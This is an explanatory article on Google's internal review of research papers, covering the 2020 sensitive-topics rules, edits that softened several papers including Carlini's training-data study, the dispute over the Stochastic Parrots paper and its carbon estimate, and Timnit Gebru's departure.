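# Internal review of research papers at Google and Google DeepMind

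## Why Google publishes research and what its reviewers checked before 2020

Google publishes hundreds of research papers a year, many of them on artificial intelligence. Its employees need the company's approval, known as pre-publication review, before they submit a paper to a journal or conference or post it online. The same rule applies at Google DeepMind, the laboratory Google formed in 2023 by merging its two main AI groups.

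Some of these researchers study what can go wrong with AI systems, including the ones that Google sells. Users, regulators and other scientists want such results, but the people who run the products may not. Google decides which of its researchers' findings outsiders may read, so it matters a great deal what its reviewers look for. Most of what outsiders know about the reviewers' criteria comes from leaked emails and from current and former employees. Google has confirmed some of it, disputed some and at times declined to comment.

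### How an AI paper becomes public

Researchers first share a draft of an AI paper with colleagues. Those who work at a company then need its approval before they submit the paper to a conference. AI researchers, unlike most scientists, publish mainly at annual conferences, so a team that misses a deadline may wait months for the next suitable one. The organisers send the paper to volunteer peer reviewers, whom conferences typically choose for their experience and expertise, according to VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020). The reviewers judge whether the work is sound and new, and the authors can usually answer their comments. If the paper is accepted, the authors prepare a final, "camera-ready" version. Many researchers also post a preprint online, where anyone can read it, before peer review has finished or even begun.

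*Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists*, a Google Research blog post, calls peer review "the crucial final check", which may be right for accuracy. Google's internal reviewers see a paper earlier, however, and may weigh the company's interests as well as the truth of the results. If they reject a paper, it cannot be submitted to any conference, whereas a paper rejected by one conference can still be submitted to another. For a preprint, the company's approval is the only substantial check before release.

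Google has a comparable rule for software, and it documents this one publicly. Staff who want to release new open-source code, even from a side project, must first create an entry in one of two internal tracking systems, Ariane or Launcher2, according to Google's instruction page *Getting Approval*. Permission to publish a paper does not include permission to release its code.

### Google's laboratories before 2020

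Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior engineers, came to lead Google Research, the company's general research division. The division included Google Brain, which Dean had cofounded and which *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) calls the company's most prominent AI lab. Brain's Ethical AI team, about a dozen people, studied the social harms of AI. Margaret Mitchell, who specialized in software that generates language from images, formed the team in late 2017. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had exposed bias in facial-analysis software, joined as co-leader in September 2018. Google had other "responsible AI" teams, but according to Simonite they had closer ties to the company's business priorities.

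Google deliberately kept research close to its products. *Google's Hybrid Approach to Research* (Spector, Norvig and Petrov, 2012) described a model in which a single team would typically explore an idea, write the production code and then help run the service. In Google Research's *Our Unique Approach to Research* (2012), Spector promoted this as an advantage because Google could study real systems with millions of users instead of artificial prototypes. The arrangement also meant that a paper could easily reveal how a product worked or make it look bad, so product managers had reason to care what the researchers wrote.

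Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 for $400 million but left it to run largely independently, according to *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind* (Smith, 2023). DeepMind recruited heavily from universities. Sid Jayakumar, who spent seven years there, told Smith that it had asked its senior hires to "replicate an academic setting within industry". Another former employee recalled an early premise that people would only do research and would not have to make money. The employees who later described Google's paper review were talking about Google, so their accounts may not apply to DeepMind.

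### Why a company gives its results away

In *Publications*, Google Research gives the company's official reason for sharing its research with everyone, including rivals: publishing lets its staff share ideas with other scientists and learn from them. Spector and colleagues listed more specific benefits, namely feedback, better-educated future hires, collaborations, and further work that builds on Google's. They also said that technology companies do research partly for prestige and partly to lower the risk of being surprised by someone else's invention.

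Recruitment probably deserves more weight than it gets in that list. Professors whose standing rests on published work are unlikely to join a laboratory that forbids publishing, and Google has wanted to hire professors. A report by the investment firm Air Street Capital, cited by VentureBeat, found that Google hired more tenured and tenure-track academics from US universities between 2004 and 2018 than any other company did. Google's output of papers rose from 13 in 2003 to 130 in 2006 and 279 in 2011, by Spector and colleagues' count. By 2020, according to an analysis that VentureBeat cited, Google contributed more to AI research conferences than any other organisation.

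The best-known product of this openness is "Attention Is All You Need", a paper that eight authors, most of them at Google, posted in June 2017. It introduced the transformer, a neural network design that weighs every word in a passage against every other word at once, instead of working through the passage in order. Engineers can spread the training over many chips, which makes it practical to use far more text. Google used the design to build BERT, a language model that it published in 2018 and was using for long search queries by October 2019. OpenAI used it for its GPT models, where the T stands for "transformer". Simonite put the training text at 3.3 billion words for BERT and almost half a trillion for GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020.

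Google lost people as well as exclusivity. Smith counted twenty top researchers behind Google's milestone papers who had left over eight years, some for other AI laboratories and some to found companies such as Character.AI, Cohere and Adept. Each of those three companies had an author of the transformer paper among its founders. It is unclear whether publishing was a commercial mistake. Outside researchers improved the transformer design in ways that Google could then use, and the design might not have stayed secret for long when the people who knew it could leave.

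Google was never open about everything. Its well-known early papers on large-scale computing, such as the one on MapReduce, a method for splitting a job across many machines, described the high-level ideas, and the company later released open-source code only for particular parts. Spector and colleagues acknowledged that Google sometimes drew criticism for publishing too little, and explained that its researchers had other ways to make an impact. By 2020 the complaint had changed, and Information Age's *Google sacks AI expert over research paper* (2020) mentioned 31 scientists who objected that Google was publishing research that others could not replicate because it depended on proprietary technology.

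### What the standard review covered

*Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters report by Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin reprinted in Insurance Journal, cites eight current and former employees who described Google's standard review as a check for pitfalls such as the disclosure of trade secrets. The report is mainly about an extra round of scrutiny that Google added that year. Google declined to comment. Information Age reported that Nicolas Le Roux, a Google scientist, gave a similar account of the standard review on Twitter. He wrote that reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material, but "never for the quality of the literature review".

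Google Walkout for Real Change, the group behind a worldwide employee protest in 2018, made public the name of Google's system for approving publications, PubApprove. In a December 2020 letter, the group wrote that nearly 30 colleagues had assessed one disputed draft before it entered the system, according to VentureBeat. The group also said that most approvals came right before the conference deadline and 41% came after it, according to Vice's *Google's Firing of an Ethics Researcher Shows the Limits*, which gave neither the number of papers nor the period. If the figures are right, reviewers were often approving papers that the conferences already had, which is consistent with a quick search for leaked secrets but hard to reconcile with a careful judgment of quality.

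Dean described a more demanding review in an email to staff, which Platformer published in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that every paper employees submit outside the company goes through review, and that Google requires two weeks for this. Reviewers often ask for changes and sometimes find a paper unsuitable for submission. He also mentioned a "bar for publication", which suggests that reviewers judged a paper's scientific quality as well as whether it revealed confidential information.

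These statements all date from December 2020, when Google and its critics were arguing over Gebru's departure and the company's refusal of one of her papers. Dean defended the refusal, while Le Roux and the Walkout group attacked it. They may still all have described the same system. Le Roux spoke only of his own submissions, and a company can reserve the right to judge quality without doing so for most papers.

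Before 2020, Google reviewed some papers more closely because of their subject. Its first paper on fairness in machine learning, published in 2016, examined how a system that makes predictions about people, such as whether they will default on a loan, can treat groups equally. Simonite reported that internal deliberations had delayed the paper for months because managers were unsure whether Google should enter a public debate about discriminatory software. Mitchell's first publication at the company was about detecting smiles accurately across races and genders. She had chosen smiles partly for their pleasant associations, but still went through rounds of meetings with lawyers over how to discuss gender and race. Other Google researchers told Simonite that AI papers quite often raised internal sensitivities, though authors could usually work through their managers' objections. One employee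 with experience of the process said that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising.

So Google was cautious about its reputation before the "sensitive topics" rules of 2020. Not every company in the industry was as cautious. In February 2018, while Gebru was at Microsoft, she and Joy Buolamwini of MIT published evidence that commercial services, including Microsoft's, identified the gender of white men almost perfectly but that of Black women very poorly. Gebru had given her bosses little warning. Simonite reports that she faced only questions from a product manager, and that her laboratory then promoted a *New York Times* article about the study on its homepage.

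### Five purposes a review can serve

Protecting secrets is the least controversial reason to hold a paper back. A trade secret is valuable because competitors do not know it. A reviewer who removes details of an unreleased chip from a paper on model training, for example, is doing the kind of review that the eight employees described to Reuters.

Reviewers may also check quality, much as peer reviewers do, and return a paper with a faulty experiment or missing references. Dean gave such a reason in 2020, writing that the paper by Gebru and her co-authors ignored too much relevant research.

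In reputational review, reviewers ask whether a paper could embarrass the company or expose it to legal or political difficulty. They may object to a paper even if it is entirely correct. Mitchell's meetings with lawyers are a mild example, since the smile paper was still published.

Competitive review protects a company's lead by checking whether a paper would help rivals or make the company's products look worse than theirs. This goes well beyond guarding trade secrets, because it can block a general scientific idea that the company would once have gladly published. Google published the transformer paper in 2017, but reviewers applying this test would have had strong grounds to hold it back.

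The remaining purpose of review is to withhold dangerous detail, which is meant to protect people outside the company. OpenAI did this in February 2019, when it published a paper on GPT-2, an early language model, but kept back the full model for nine months out of concern that people would use it to produce misleading text in bulk. That case suggests that a reviewer can sometimes remove the hazardous part and approve the rest for publication.

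A single refusal can serve several of these purposes. Suppose a researcher finds a string of text that makes her employer's chatbot print other customers' home addresses, and her manager refuses to let her publish the paper. The refusal keeps the method from spreading, spares the company a lawsuit and prevents rivals from using the result in their sales pitches. If she ran only a few dozen trials, the manager can also truthfully say the evidence is thin. She may hear only the most respectable of these reasons, and the public will hear none. Results like hers are adverse findings, which show a flaw, harm or weakness in a system, especially one that the employer sells.

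The reason a manager gives is therefore weak evidence of why a paper was stopped. Whether reviewers make the same demands of papers that make the company look good is better evidence. Simonite reported that Mitchell's smile paper met a hesitancy that more conventional AI projects did not seem to face. In a tweet that Information Age reproduced, Le Roux wrote that the easiest way to discriminate is to set strict rules and then choose when and against whom to enforce them.

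## The "sensitive topics" rules of 2020

In 2020 Google added an extra review for research on subjects it considered sensitive. It asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public-relations teams before starting work on any subject on a list. Reuters made this sensitive-topics review public on 23 December 2020, in a report that Insurance Journal reprinted. The report was based on internal web pages, internal correspondence and interviews with researchers. Three current employees said the policy had begun in June, though Reuters could not determine the date of the page that explained it.

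Google declined to comment on the report. It came closest to confirming the policy at a staff meeting in February 2021, where Jeff Dean said the review "is and was confusing". Reuters heard a recording of the meeting and two sources confirmed its content, according to BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). Google also declined to comment on the meeting.

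### The listed subjects

The list contained dozens of subjects, of which Reuters named fewer than twenty. Several were techniques for judging people: face analysis, sentiment analysis (software that infers feelings or opinions), and sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. The list also included politically delicate subjects, such as China, Iran, Israel, religion and COVID-19, and industries, including oil, insurance, telecoms, home security and self-driving vehicles. Location data, systems that recommend or personalise web content, and bias in Google's own services were also on the list.

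Google told research staff on an internal page that, more and more often, "seemingly inoffensive projects raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". It attributed this to advances in technology and a more complex "external environment". Since the page names reputation as a concern, the claim that Google practised reputational review does not depend on its critics. There is a clear legal reason to review face-analysis projects, because some places restrict the collection of biometric data. The reason for reviewing studies of bias in Google's services is less clear-cut. Such a study could expose the company to a discrimination claim, but it is also the kind most likely to produce an adverse finding about a Google product.

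Google's standard review covered papers that researchers wanted to submit, whereas the new rules asked them to consult before pursuing a listed subject. If a lawyer talks a researcher out of a project at that point, there is no draft to compare with a published version. The cases Reuters described all involved papers already in draft, and in some of them officials stepped in late. It is not known how many projects the early consultations changed or ended.

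### The recommender-system paper

In the summer of 2020, shortly before publication, a senior Google manager reviewed a study of recommender systems, which choose what to show each user, such as the videos in a YouTube feed. The manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone" and added, "This doesn't mean we should hide from the real challenges" that the software posed. Reuters based its report on internal correspondence that someone read to its reporters. Its headline, as printed in Business Recorder's *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020), includes only the first half of the instruction.

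The changes to the paper went beyond its tone, although the manager's full comment may have been an ordinary editorial request to keep the problems in and sound less alarmed about them. A draft that Reuters saw included "concerns" that recommender systems can promote "disinformation, discriminatory or otherwise unfair results" and "insufficient diversity of content", and can lead to "political polarization". According to Reuters, the final publication instead says that the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content".

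The new list replaces most of the harms in the old one with their opposites. Disinformation became accurate information, unfair results became fairness, and too little diversity became diversity. Polarization has no counterpart in the phrase Reuters quoted. Both versions can be true, since what a recommender system promotes depends on what its designers tell it to optimise, but only the draft includes a warning about harm. Because Reuters quoted only short phrases and the draft is not public, it is hard to tell how much the rest of the paper changed.

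The draft had also mentioned YouTube. A researcher later wrote to the reviewers that the authors had "updated to remove all references to Google products". The published paper, "What are you optimizing for? Aligning Recommender Systems with Human Values", also does not credit Google researchers, so a reader would not know that employees of YouTube's owner had worked on it. Reuters could not determine why the credit was missing. The researchers may have removed their names in protest, or the company may have wanted no visible connection with the paper.

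### The translation paper

A single source told Reuters that company reviewers had asked for changes to a December 2020 paper on AI for understanding a foreign language, and that the paper then softened a reference to mistakes by Google Translate. Reuters did not name the paper. It reported that the published version mentions using Google Translate, and says in a separate sentence that part of the method was to "review and fix inaccurate translations".

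A careful reader can still conclude from the two sentences that Google Translate made errors, so this looks like the mildest of the reported edits. But only a product's owner would want such an edit. If the paper had used a rival's translation service, a Google reviewer would have had little reason to object to a sentence about its mistakes.

### The paper on training data

Language models can reproduce passages from their training text. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this on OpenAI's GPT-2, which output real people's names, phone numbers and email addresses. Four of the twelve authors listed Google as their affiliation, and the rest were at OpenAI, Apple and four universities. The researchers said they chose GPT-2 partly for ethical reasons, since its training data was already public. The result still mattered to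 Google because Gmail uses a language model to complete users' sentences.

Reuters gave a first account of the review in its December report. One Google employee called it a "long-haul", with more than 100 email exchanges between researchers and reviewers. A person familiar with the matter said that a draft described how such leaks could infringe copyright or violate European privacy law, and that the authors removed the discussion of these legal risks after company reviews.

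Nicholas Carlini, the paper's first author, gave a fuller account two months later. On 8 February 2021 he emailed hundreds of colleagues about 1,200 words on what he called "deeply insidious" edits by company lawyers. When a lawyer makes academics change "concern" or "worrying" to something nicer, he wrote, "this is very much Big Brother stepping in". Reuters saw the email and reported its contents in the story that BusinessLIVE carried. Carlini did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment. He left the company in 2025, partly over friction in publishing his research, as the software developer Simon Willison noted in *Career Update*.

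Google disputed his account of the motive. It told Reuters that it had no issue with the paper's topics, but had edited the paper thoroughly because it used some legal terms inaccurately. It denied that the lawyers were trying to control the tone. Google therefore confirmed the legal edit, but the list of particular words comes from Carlini's email.

The draft that went to the lawyers is not public. The authors posted the first version of the paper on 14 December 2020 and a revised one in June 2021, four months after Carlini's email. The revised version only partly matches the email.

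| Edit that Carlini's email described | Revised version of June 2021 |
|---|---|
| Change "concerns" to "considerations" | "Concerns" appears, in a passage on research ethics |
| Change "dangers" to "risks" | "Dangers" appears, in the conclusion |
| Delete "sensitive" | The word occurs many times |
| Delete "breach" | The word is absent from the body of the paper |
| Delete references to Google technology | Gmail's autocomplete model and T5, a Google language model, both appear |
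| Delete the finding that AI leaked copyrighted content | No such statement appears |

The authors may have restored some of these words after the dispute became public. Their December abstract used "For example" to introduce the finding that larger models are more vulnerable. The revised abstract uses "Worryingly", which is close to a word that Carlini's email defended. No source explains the change. Another possibility is that the lawyers had objected to a word only in particular sentences. Neither reference to Google technology is flattering. The authors named T5 among the leading models whose developers had not used privacy-preserving training, and gave Gmail's model as an example of one whose training data would be private.

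The revised version does not include the copyright finding. This fits both the email and Reuters' December account, although that account's unnamed source could have been Carlini himself. The revised version has nothing on European privacy law either, but much of the underlying evidence remains. Carlini and colleagues reported 31 samples that contained memorised source code, and extended one snippet into an entire file of 1,450 lines, word for word. They reported that they could almost never recover the original authorship notices or terms of use along with the code.

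They also disputed a common view that the copying from any given work is likely to be "at most, *de minimis*", a legal phrase for too little to matter. They quoted this from a submission on intellectual property by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. The implications of the results would be clear to a copyright lawyer, but other readers might easily miss them.

### Two other public accounts

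Carlini described the research on Google's own blog the day after the paper appeared. The title of his post, *Privacy Considerations in Large Language Models* (Carlini, 2020), uses "considerations", the word that the lawyers reportedly preferred, but the post itself calls data leaks a "risk" and a possible "concern". He also wrote of language models' "great utility and flexibility", in a passage quoted in VentureBeat's *Google, Apple, and others show large language models trained on public data*. The post is blander than the paper, as corporate blog posts usually are, and there is no evidence that anyone imposed the wording on him.

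That same month, four co-authors without a Google affiliation wrote a blunter account for an AI research blog at the University of California, Berkeley. The post, reprinted by AIhub as *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (2021), lists copyright infringement and the misuse of personal information among the regulatory questions that memorisation raises. The four also gave GPT-3 the beginning of a chapter from a Harry Potter novel. The model reproduced about 240 words, roughly a page, before its first mistake, according to a passage quoted in *Thoughts on "Does GPT-2 Know Your Phone Number?"* by the blogger quuxplusone (2020). Reuters mentioned the Harry Potter page among the team's findings but did not report whether it had been in the draft that Google reviewed.

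There is no report that the four wrote their post in response to the lawyers' edits. But the copyright question became public before the end of the month because some of the researchers did not work for Google. If all twelve had been Google employees, the company could have required approval for the blog post too.

The New York Times later sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Willison's blog entry *8th January 2024* compared the Harry Potter result to the suit's examples of GPT-4 reproducing the newspaper's articles.

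### Edits of tone and deletions of findings

Changing "dangers" to "risks" alters a paper's tone but not its measurements. Other researchers lose almost nothing from the change, but a legislator or journalist who cannot interpret the numbers may lose more, because they have to rely on the experts' opinion of how serious the findings are. Carlini's complaint was essentially that lawyers had overruled the researchers' opinion.

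Google's explanation that the legal terms were inaccurate is reasonable for part of what was removed from the training-data paper. Whether copying infringes copyright depends on exceptions that computer scientists aren't trained in, and a plaintiff could quote a Google employee's paper against Google. But people don't need legal training to know that a recent novel or news article is under copyright. A lawyer concerned only with accuracy could have removed "infringes" and kept "copyrighted".

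The recommender paper shows that the distinction can fail in practice. The manager asked only for a positive tone, but the published version listed possible benefits in place of possible harms. Removing product names softens the language but also takes out information, because people who use YouTube would learn more from a paper that mentions it than from one about recommender systems in general.

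It is unclear how often this happened. Reuters found at least three papers whose authors Google had asked not to cast its technology in a negative light. Dean said that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI development in the last year, among more than 1,000 projects in total. The three cases may have been rare exceptions, or just the ones that employees were willing to describe to reporters. Reuters did not say how many papers had gone through the sensitive-topics review or make clear whether all three had. No one has reported Google's reviewers asking authors to tone down praise of a Google product, though people would have been unlikely to leak such a request.

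Google's website promised its scientists "substantial" freedom, but four staff researchers, including Margaret Mitchell, told Reuters they believed the company was starting to interfere with crucial studies of potential harms. Mitchell said that if Google stopped researchers from publishing for reasons unrelated to "high-quality peer review", it would have "a serious problem of censorship". The three edited papers do not quite fit that description, because all three were published. Google's refusal of the "stochastic parrots" paper fits it better, but Reuters could not determine whether that paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review.

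## What the "stochastic parrots" paper argued and what Google objected to

In November 2020, Google told Timnit Gebru and her colleagues at the company to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models from a conference. The conference later accepted and published the paper, so readers can check whether it left out relevant research, as Jeff Dean complained.

The paper began when Gebru messaged Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, to ask whether she had written anything on the ethics of large language models. Bender had not, and the two decided to work on it together, according to a passage from Simonite's article quoted in Language Log's *Stochastic parrots*. Five others joined them, including Margaret Mitchell. The published version, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), lists only four authors, with Mitchell appearing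 as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". According to a note at the end, an employer had required some of the seven to remove their names. Bender's lecture slides, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots* (2022), credit all seven.

### Language models in 2020

Bender and colleagues use "language model" to mean any system that learns to estimate how likely a word or character is, given the text before it or on both sides of it. A model can write by repeatedly adding a likely next word to the text. Older models usually based their predictions on no more than the last five words, while transformers use far more text and can stay on topic for several paragraphs.

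The paper's subtitle is "Can Language Models Be Too Big?" By 2020 developers were competing on size, measured by the amount of training text and the number of parameters, the adjustable values in which a model stores what it has learned. BERT had 340 million parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. GPT-3 could also attempt a new task after seeing a few examples, without retraining. Larger models kept scoring higher on tests, so developers had good reason to keep increasing size.

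### The case against ever larger models

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" reviewed other researchers' findings and reported no new experiments. It began with energy and money. Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum had estimated in 2019 that developing one model with an automated search for a better design emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. They also estimated that such a search cost about $150,000 in computing for each gain of 0.1 on BLEU, a standard score for translations.

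Bender and colleagues also asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives, which is likely to be underwater by 2100, to suffer environmental harm from English models when nobody was building comparable ones for Dhivehi, their language. High costs also shut poorer researchers out of the field.

"Stochastic Parrots" also objected that nobody knew what was in the training data. It used the term "documentation debt" for datasets that have no proper records and are too large to document afterwards. It recommended budgeting for documentation from the start and collecting only as much text as the budget covered. Developers who followed this rule strictly would probably never have built GPT-3. Gebru and Mitchell had already helped design forms of documentation, including the model card, in which a developer reports a model's properties, tests and safety results.

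"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that even a huge sample of the web over-represents dominant points of view, because other people's writing is lost at each stage of collection. OpenAI gathered GPT-2's training text from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of Reddit's US users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Harassment drives some groups away from popular sites. For one large web dataset, developers then discarded every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them sexual, which probably also removed pages written by and for gay people. Models trained on such data pick up its prejudices. BERT, for example, associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words. Retraining is expensive, so a model may also preserve attitudes that society has since abandoned.

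"Stochastic Parrots" also argued that large models were drawing effort away from better research. BERT and its successors were getting high scores on tests of language understanding, and about 26% of papers sampled from three conferences since 2018 cited BERT. But when researchers removed accidental clues from some of the tests, they found that the models had been relying on those clues. The paper argued that the time spent on these tests could have gone into building systems that capture meaning, or smaller datasets that people could check.

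When people read fluent text, they automatically imagine someone who meant it. According to Bender and colleagues, a language model has no intention to communicate and no model of the world, so any meaning comes from the reader. They describe it as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities but "without any reference to meaning". The paper's title calls such models "stochastic parrots", where "stochastic" means governed by chance. A model may still combine the pieces in new ways rather than repeat whole sentences.

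Trusting such text can cause harm. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Other researchers had shown that GPT-3 could write as a conspiracy theorist, an ability extremists could use to fill a message board with imaginary supporters. The authors' underlying worry was that such text can enter a conversation without anyone being accountable for it.

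### Empirical and philosophical claims

Researchers can check many of these claims by measurement, including those about emissions, the age and sex of Reddit users, and BERT's associations with disability. The experiments with accidental clues support the claim that language models understand nothing for particular models and tests, but the general claim rests on a theoretical argument that Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020. They argued that language pairs form with meaning, and that a model trained only on form can't learn the meaning.

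No test score, however high, will persuade someone who accepts that premise. A critic has to dispute the premise itself, for instance by arguing that a system can learn enough about the world from how people use words. Most of the harms do not depend on who is right. For example, police can arrest a man over a bad translation of his post whether or not the software understood it.

The proposal to slow down also involves value judgments. Two people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether better translation is worth the emissions.

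### Dean's two objections

In the email that Platformer published, Dean complained that the paper discussed the environmental impact of large models but disregarded later research "showing much greater efficiencies", and that it raised concerns about bias without taking account of recent work to reduce it. He did not name any studies. When Gebru had told him about the draft that October, he replied that it was "Definitely not my area of expertise", according to Simonite's article as quoted by Language Log. In the published email, though, he wrote that a cross-functional team had reviewed the paper.

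The draft is not public, but Bender gave a copy to MIT Technology Review, which reported on it in *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*. The magazine called its list of 128 references notably long. The draft mentioned several attempts to make language models smaller and cheaper and to measure their bias, but argued that these had not been enough. So if Dean meant that the authors had ignored efficiency altogether, he was wrong. Bender told the magazine she was "very open" to hearing which other references they should include.

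The published version has 158 references, some of them to work that appeared after the refusal, such as the paper on training data by Carlini and colleagues. It lists several ways to shrink a model, including distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, and cites a 2015 paper on distillation that Dean co-wrote. The authors acknowledge that the smaller models sometimes match the original, but object that making them still takes large amounts of data and computing. It is unclear how much of this passage was in the draft.

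Dean's complaint about bias is better supported. MIT Technology Review's account of the draft mentioned work on measuring bias, but none on reducing it. Even the published version says little about how to fix a model that is already biased. Its authors preferred choosing the training text carefully from the start to filtering it later, which they considered haphazard.

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), which Dean co-wrote, hints at what he may have had in mind. It describes the parrots paper as raising "several legitimate issues" and cites four other works on fairness and bias alongside it, including Google's account of reducing gender bias in Google Translate. None of the four is among the parrots paper's 158 references. Three of them were about translation or text classification, so a survey of general language models could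 reasonably have left them out, but a paragraph on attempts to reduce bias would have made the parrots paper more complete.

### The carbon estimate

Patterson and colleagues also recalculated the 284 tonnes. The number came from a Google project that used neural architecture search, in which software tries out many designs for a network and keeps the best ones. In this case it tried about 15,000 designs over 979 million training steps. Strubell's team had no record of the electricity, so they estimated the emissions by multiplying four numbers:

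emissions = chips × training steps × hours per step × emissions per chip-hour

They assumed that each step trained a full-size model on eight chips for 0.00028 hours. At 0.2855 pounds of carbon dioxide per chip-hour, this comes to 626,155 pounds, or 284 tonnes. But Google's researchers had saved money by testing the designs on a smaller model, with an eighth as much text in each step. Each step therefore needed only one chip for 0.00012 hours, which reduces the estimate to 33,544 pounds. They had also used Google's own chips, which did more work per unit of electricity, in a data centre with less overhead than the US average.

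| Basis of the estimate | Emissions in tonnes |
|---|---|
| Full-size models, ordinary chips, average US data centre (Strubell and colleagues) | 284 |
| Small models, same chips and data centre (Patterson and colleagues) | 15.2 |
| Small models, Google's chips and data centre (Patterson and colleagues) | 3.2 |

The estimate in the parrots paper was therefore about 88 times too high for the search that Google actually ran. The paper also described the estimate as the emissions from training a model, but it was for a search that Google could run once to find a design it could reuse. Google used that design for a chatbot called Meena and avoided 48.5 tonnes of emissions, about 15 times what the search had produced.

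Dean's side was right about this number, but the correction came out in April 2021, about five months after the refusal and a month after the conference, so Gebru and her co-authors couldn't have cited it. Patterson and colleagues, who included the researchers behind the original search, conceded that the details needed for an accurate estimate were scattered through the 2019 paper on that search. Google's reviewers could have asked those researchers in 2020, but nothing in Dean's email suggests that anyone had spotted the error.

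Even after the correction, training a large model could still produce high emissions. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 had emitted 552 tonnes, nearly twice the number they were correcting and about as much as three round trips by a passenger jet between San Francisco and New York. But they estimated only 4.3 tonnes for GShard, a Google translation model with more than three times as many parameters, because it uses a small part of its network for each word. The parrots paper lists GShard as an example of growing model size without mentioning this. Google had described GShard's design publicly in June 2020, so Dean could fairly have cited GShard as evidence that a bigger model need not use more energy.

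The two sides were closer on policy. Patterson and colleagues endorsed Strubell's call for researchers to report their computing and to judge models partly on efficiency, and they thanked her for suggestions on their paper. A follow-up, *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), calculated that good practice could cut training emissions 65-fold within two years for a model as good as the original transformer. Total emissions might not fall, however, because developers may use the savings to train larger models. Patterson and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that cheaper training might also lead more people to train models.

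### Revision or withdrawal

Reviewers routinely ask authors to add references or check a number borrowed from an earlier study, and authors can often do so in a few days. Omissions matter more in a survey, whose value lies largely in its coverage. ENN's *Large computer language models carry environmental social risks* reported that Bender called the paper the first exhaustive review of the literature on these risks, a description that invited a strict standard. A journal might well reject a survey that left out the main evidence on the other side. But the draft did mention research on efficiency, and readers could have weighed for themselves the authors' opinion that it was insufficient.

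The conference accepted the paper nine days after Gebru's exit, according to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*. Its reviewers let the mistaken figure of 284 tonnes into print, but they evidently did not consider the paper's faults serious enough to reject it. Dean had written that Google aimed to "rival peer-reviewed journals" in rigour, MIT Technology Review reported. Journals usually tell authors what is wrong and let them respond. Gebru wrote in her email, also published by Platformer, that she had asked what could be changed and was again ordered to retract.

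Dean's objections would have justified asking for revisions, but they do not explain the order to withdraw the paper. Google may have had a commercial motive, because the paper repeatedly discussed BERT, which was by then part of Google's search engine. Yet the Language Log writer called the published version "bland and uncontroversial" and found it hard to see how it could have harmed Google. Simonite could not establish who had decided to stop the paper, or why.

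### How the claims have held up

Developers went on to train much larger models, and the paper's doubts about doing so now look too pessimistic. These models can write working software, so it is hard to argue that the research behind them was misdirected. The paper's concerns about undocumented data and about text that no one is accountable for still apply, because many companies disclose little about their training data and far more people now rely on what the models write.

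The parrot description also fits current systems less well. It was meant for models trained only to predict text, but developers now usually train models further on people's ratings of their answers and on problems with checkable solutions. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined the internal workings of one such model. They found that when it wrote rhyming verse, it had often identified possible rhymes before starting the line, which is hard to reconcile with "haphazardly" stitching words together. Bender's argument about meaning could still hold, since a system might plan its words without meaning anything by them.

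## Timnit Gebru's exit and the dispute over the review rules

Google approved the "stochastic parrots" paper in October 2020, one day after its authors submitted it for internal review. Six weeks later, a vice president told them to withdraw it or take the Google employees' names off it. By the end of 2 December, Timnit Gebru no longer worked at the company. She and Google agree on most of what happened in between, but not on whether the authors broke the review rules or whether she resigned.

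### The approval and the order to withdraw

Gebru submitted the paper on 7 October and had approval the next day, according to Vice. Jeff Dean gave a similar account, without dates, in his email to staff. He wrote that the authors shared the paper a day before its deadline, then got approval and submitted it without waiting for reviewers' comments. He did not say who had approved it. In a letter of 7 December, quoted by VentureBeat, colleagues of Gebru wrote that her manager Samy Bengio and a subject expert had first approved the paper in September. That may have been an earlier step than the formal approval in October.

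Simonite reported that before the order came, Gebru had told Dean, Google's communications department and Marian Croak about the paper, and that Croak, an engineering executive on an internal technology review panel, had asked for a copy. In the email to colleagues that Platformer published, Gebru wrote that she had alerted the public-relations and policy teams before she started writing the paper, and that over two months they only asked her for updates.

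Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that she received the order to retract the paper on the Thursday before Thanksgiving, 19 November. Google declined to comment on the interview. According to her email, a meeting for 4:30 p.m. had appeared in her calendar at about 2 p.m., and nobody would tell her what it was about. Megan Kacholia, a vice president at Google Research, then told her that "it has been decided" that she must retract the paper by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. The conference had set no deadline for that day.

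Accounts differ on who objected to the paper. According to Simonite, Gebru recalled Kacholia saying that product leaders and others inside the company found the work unacceptable. Dean wrote that a "cross functional team" had reviewed the paper as part of the regular process, and that he and Kacholia had made the final decision. Both accounts could be true if the team included product leaders.

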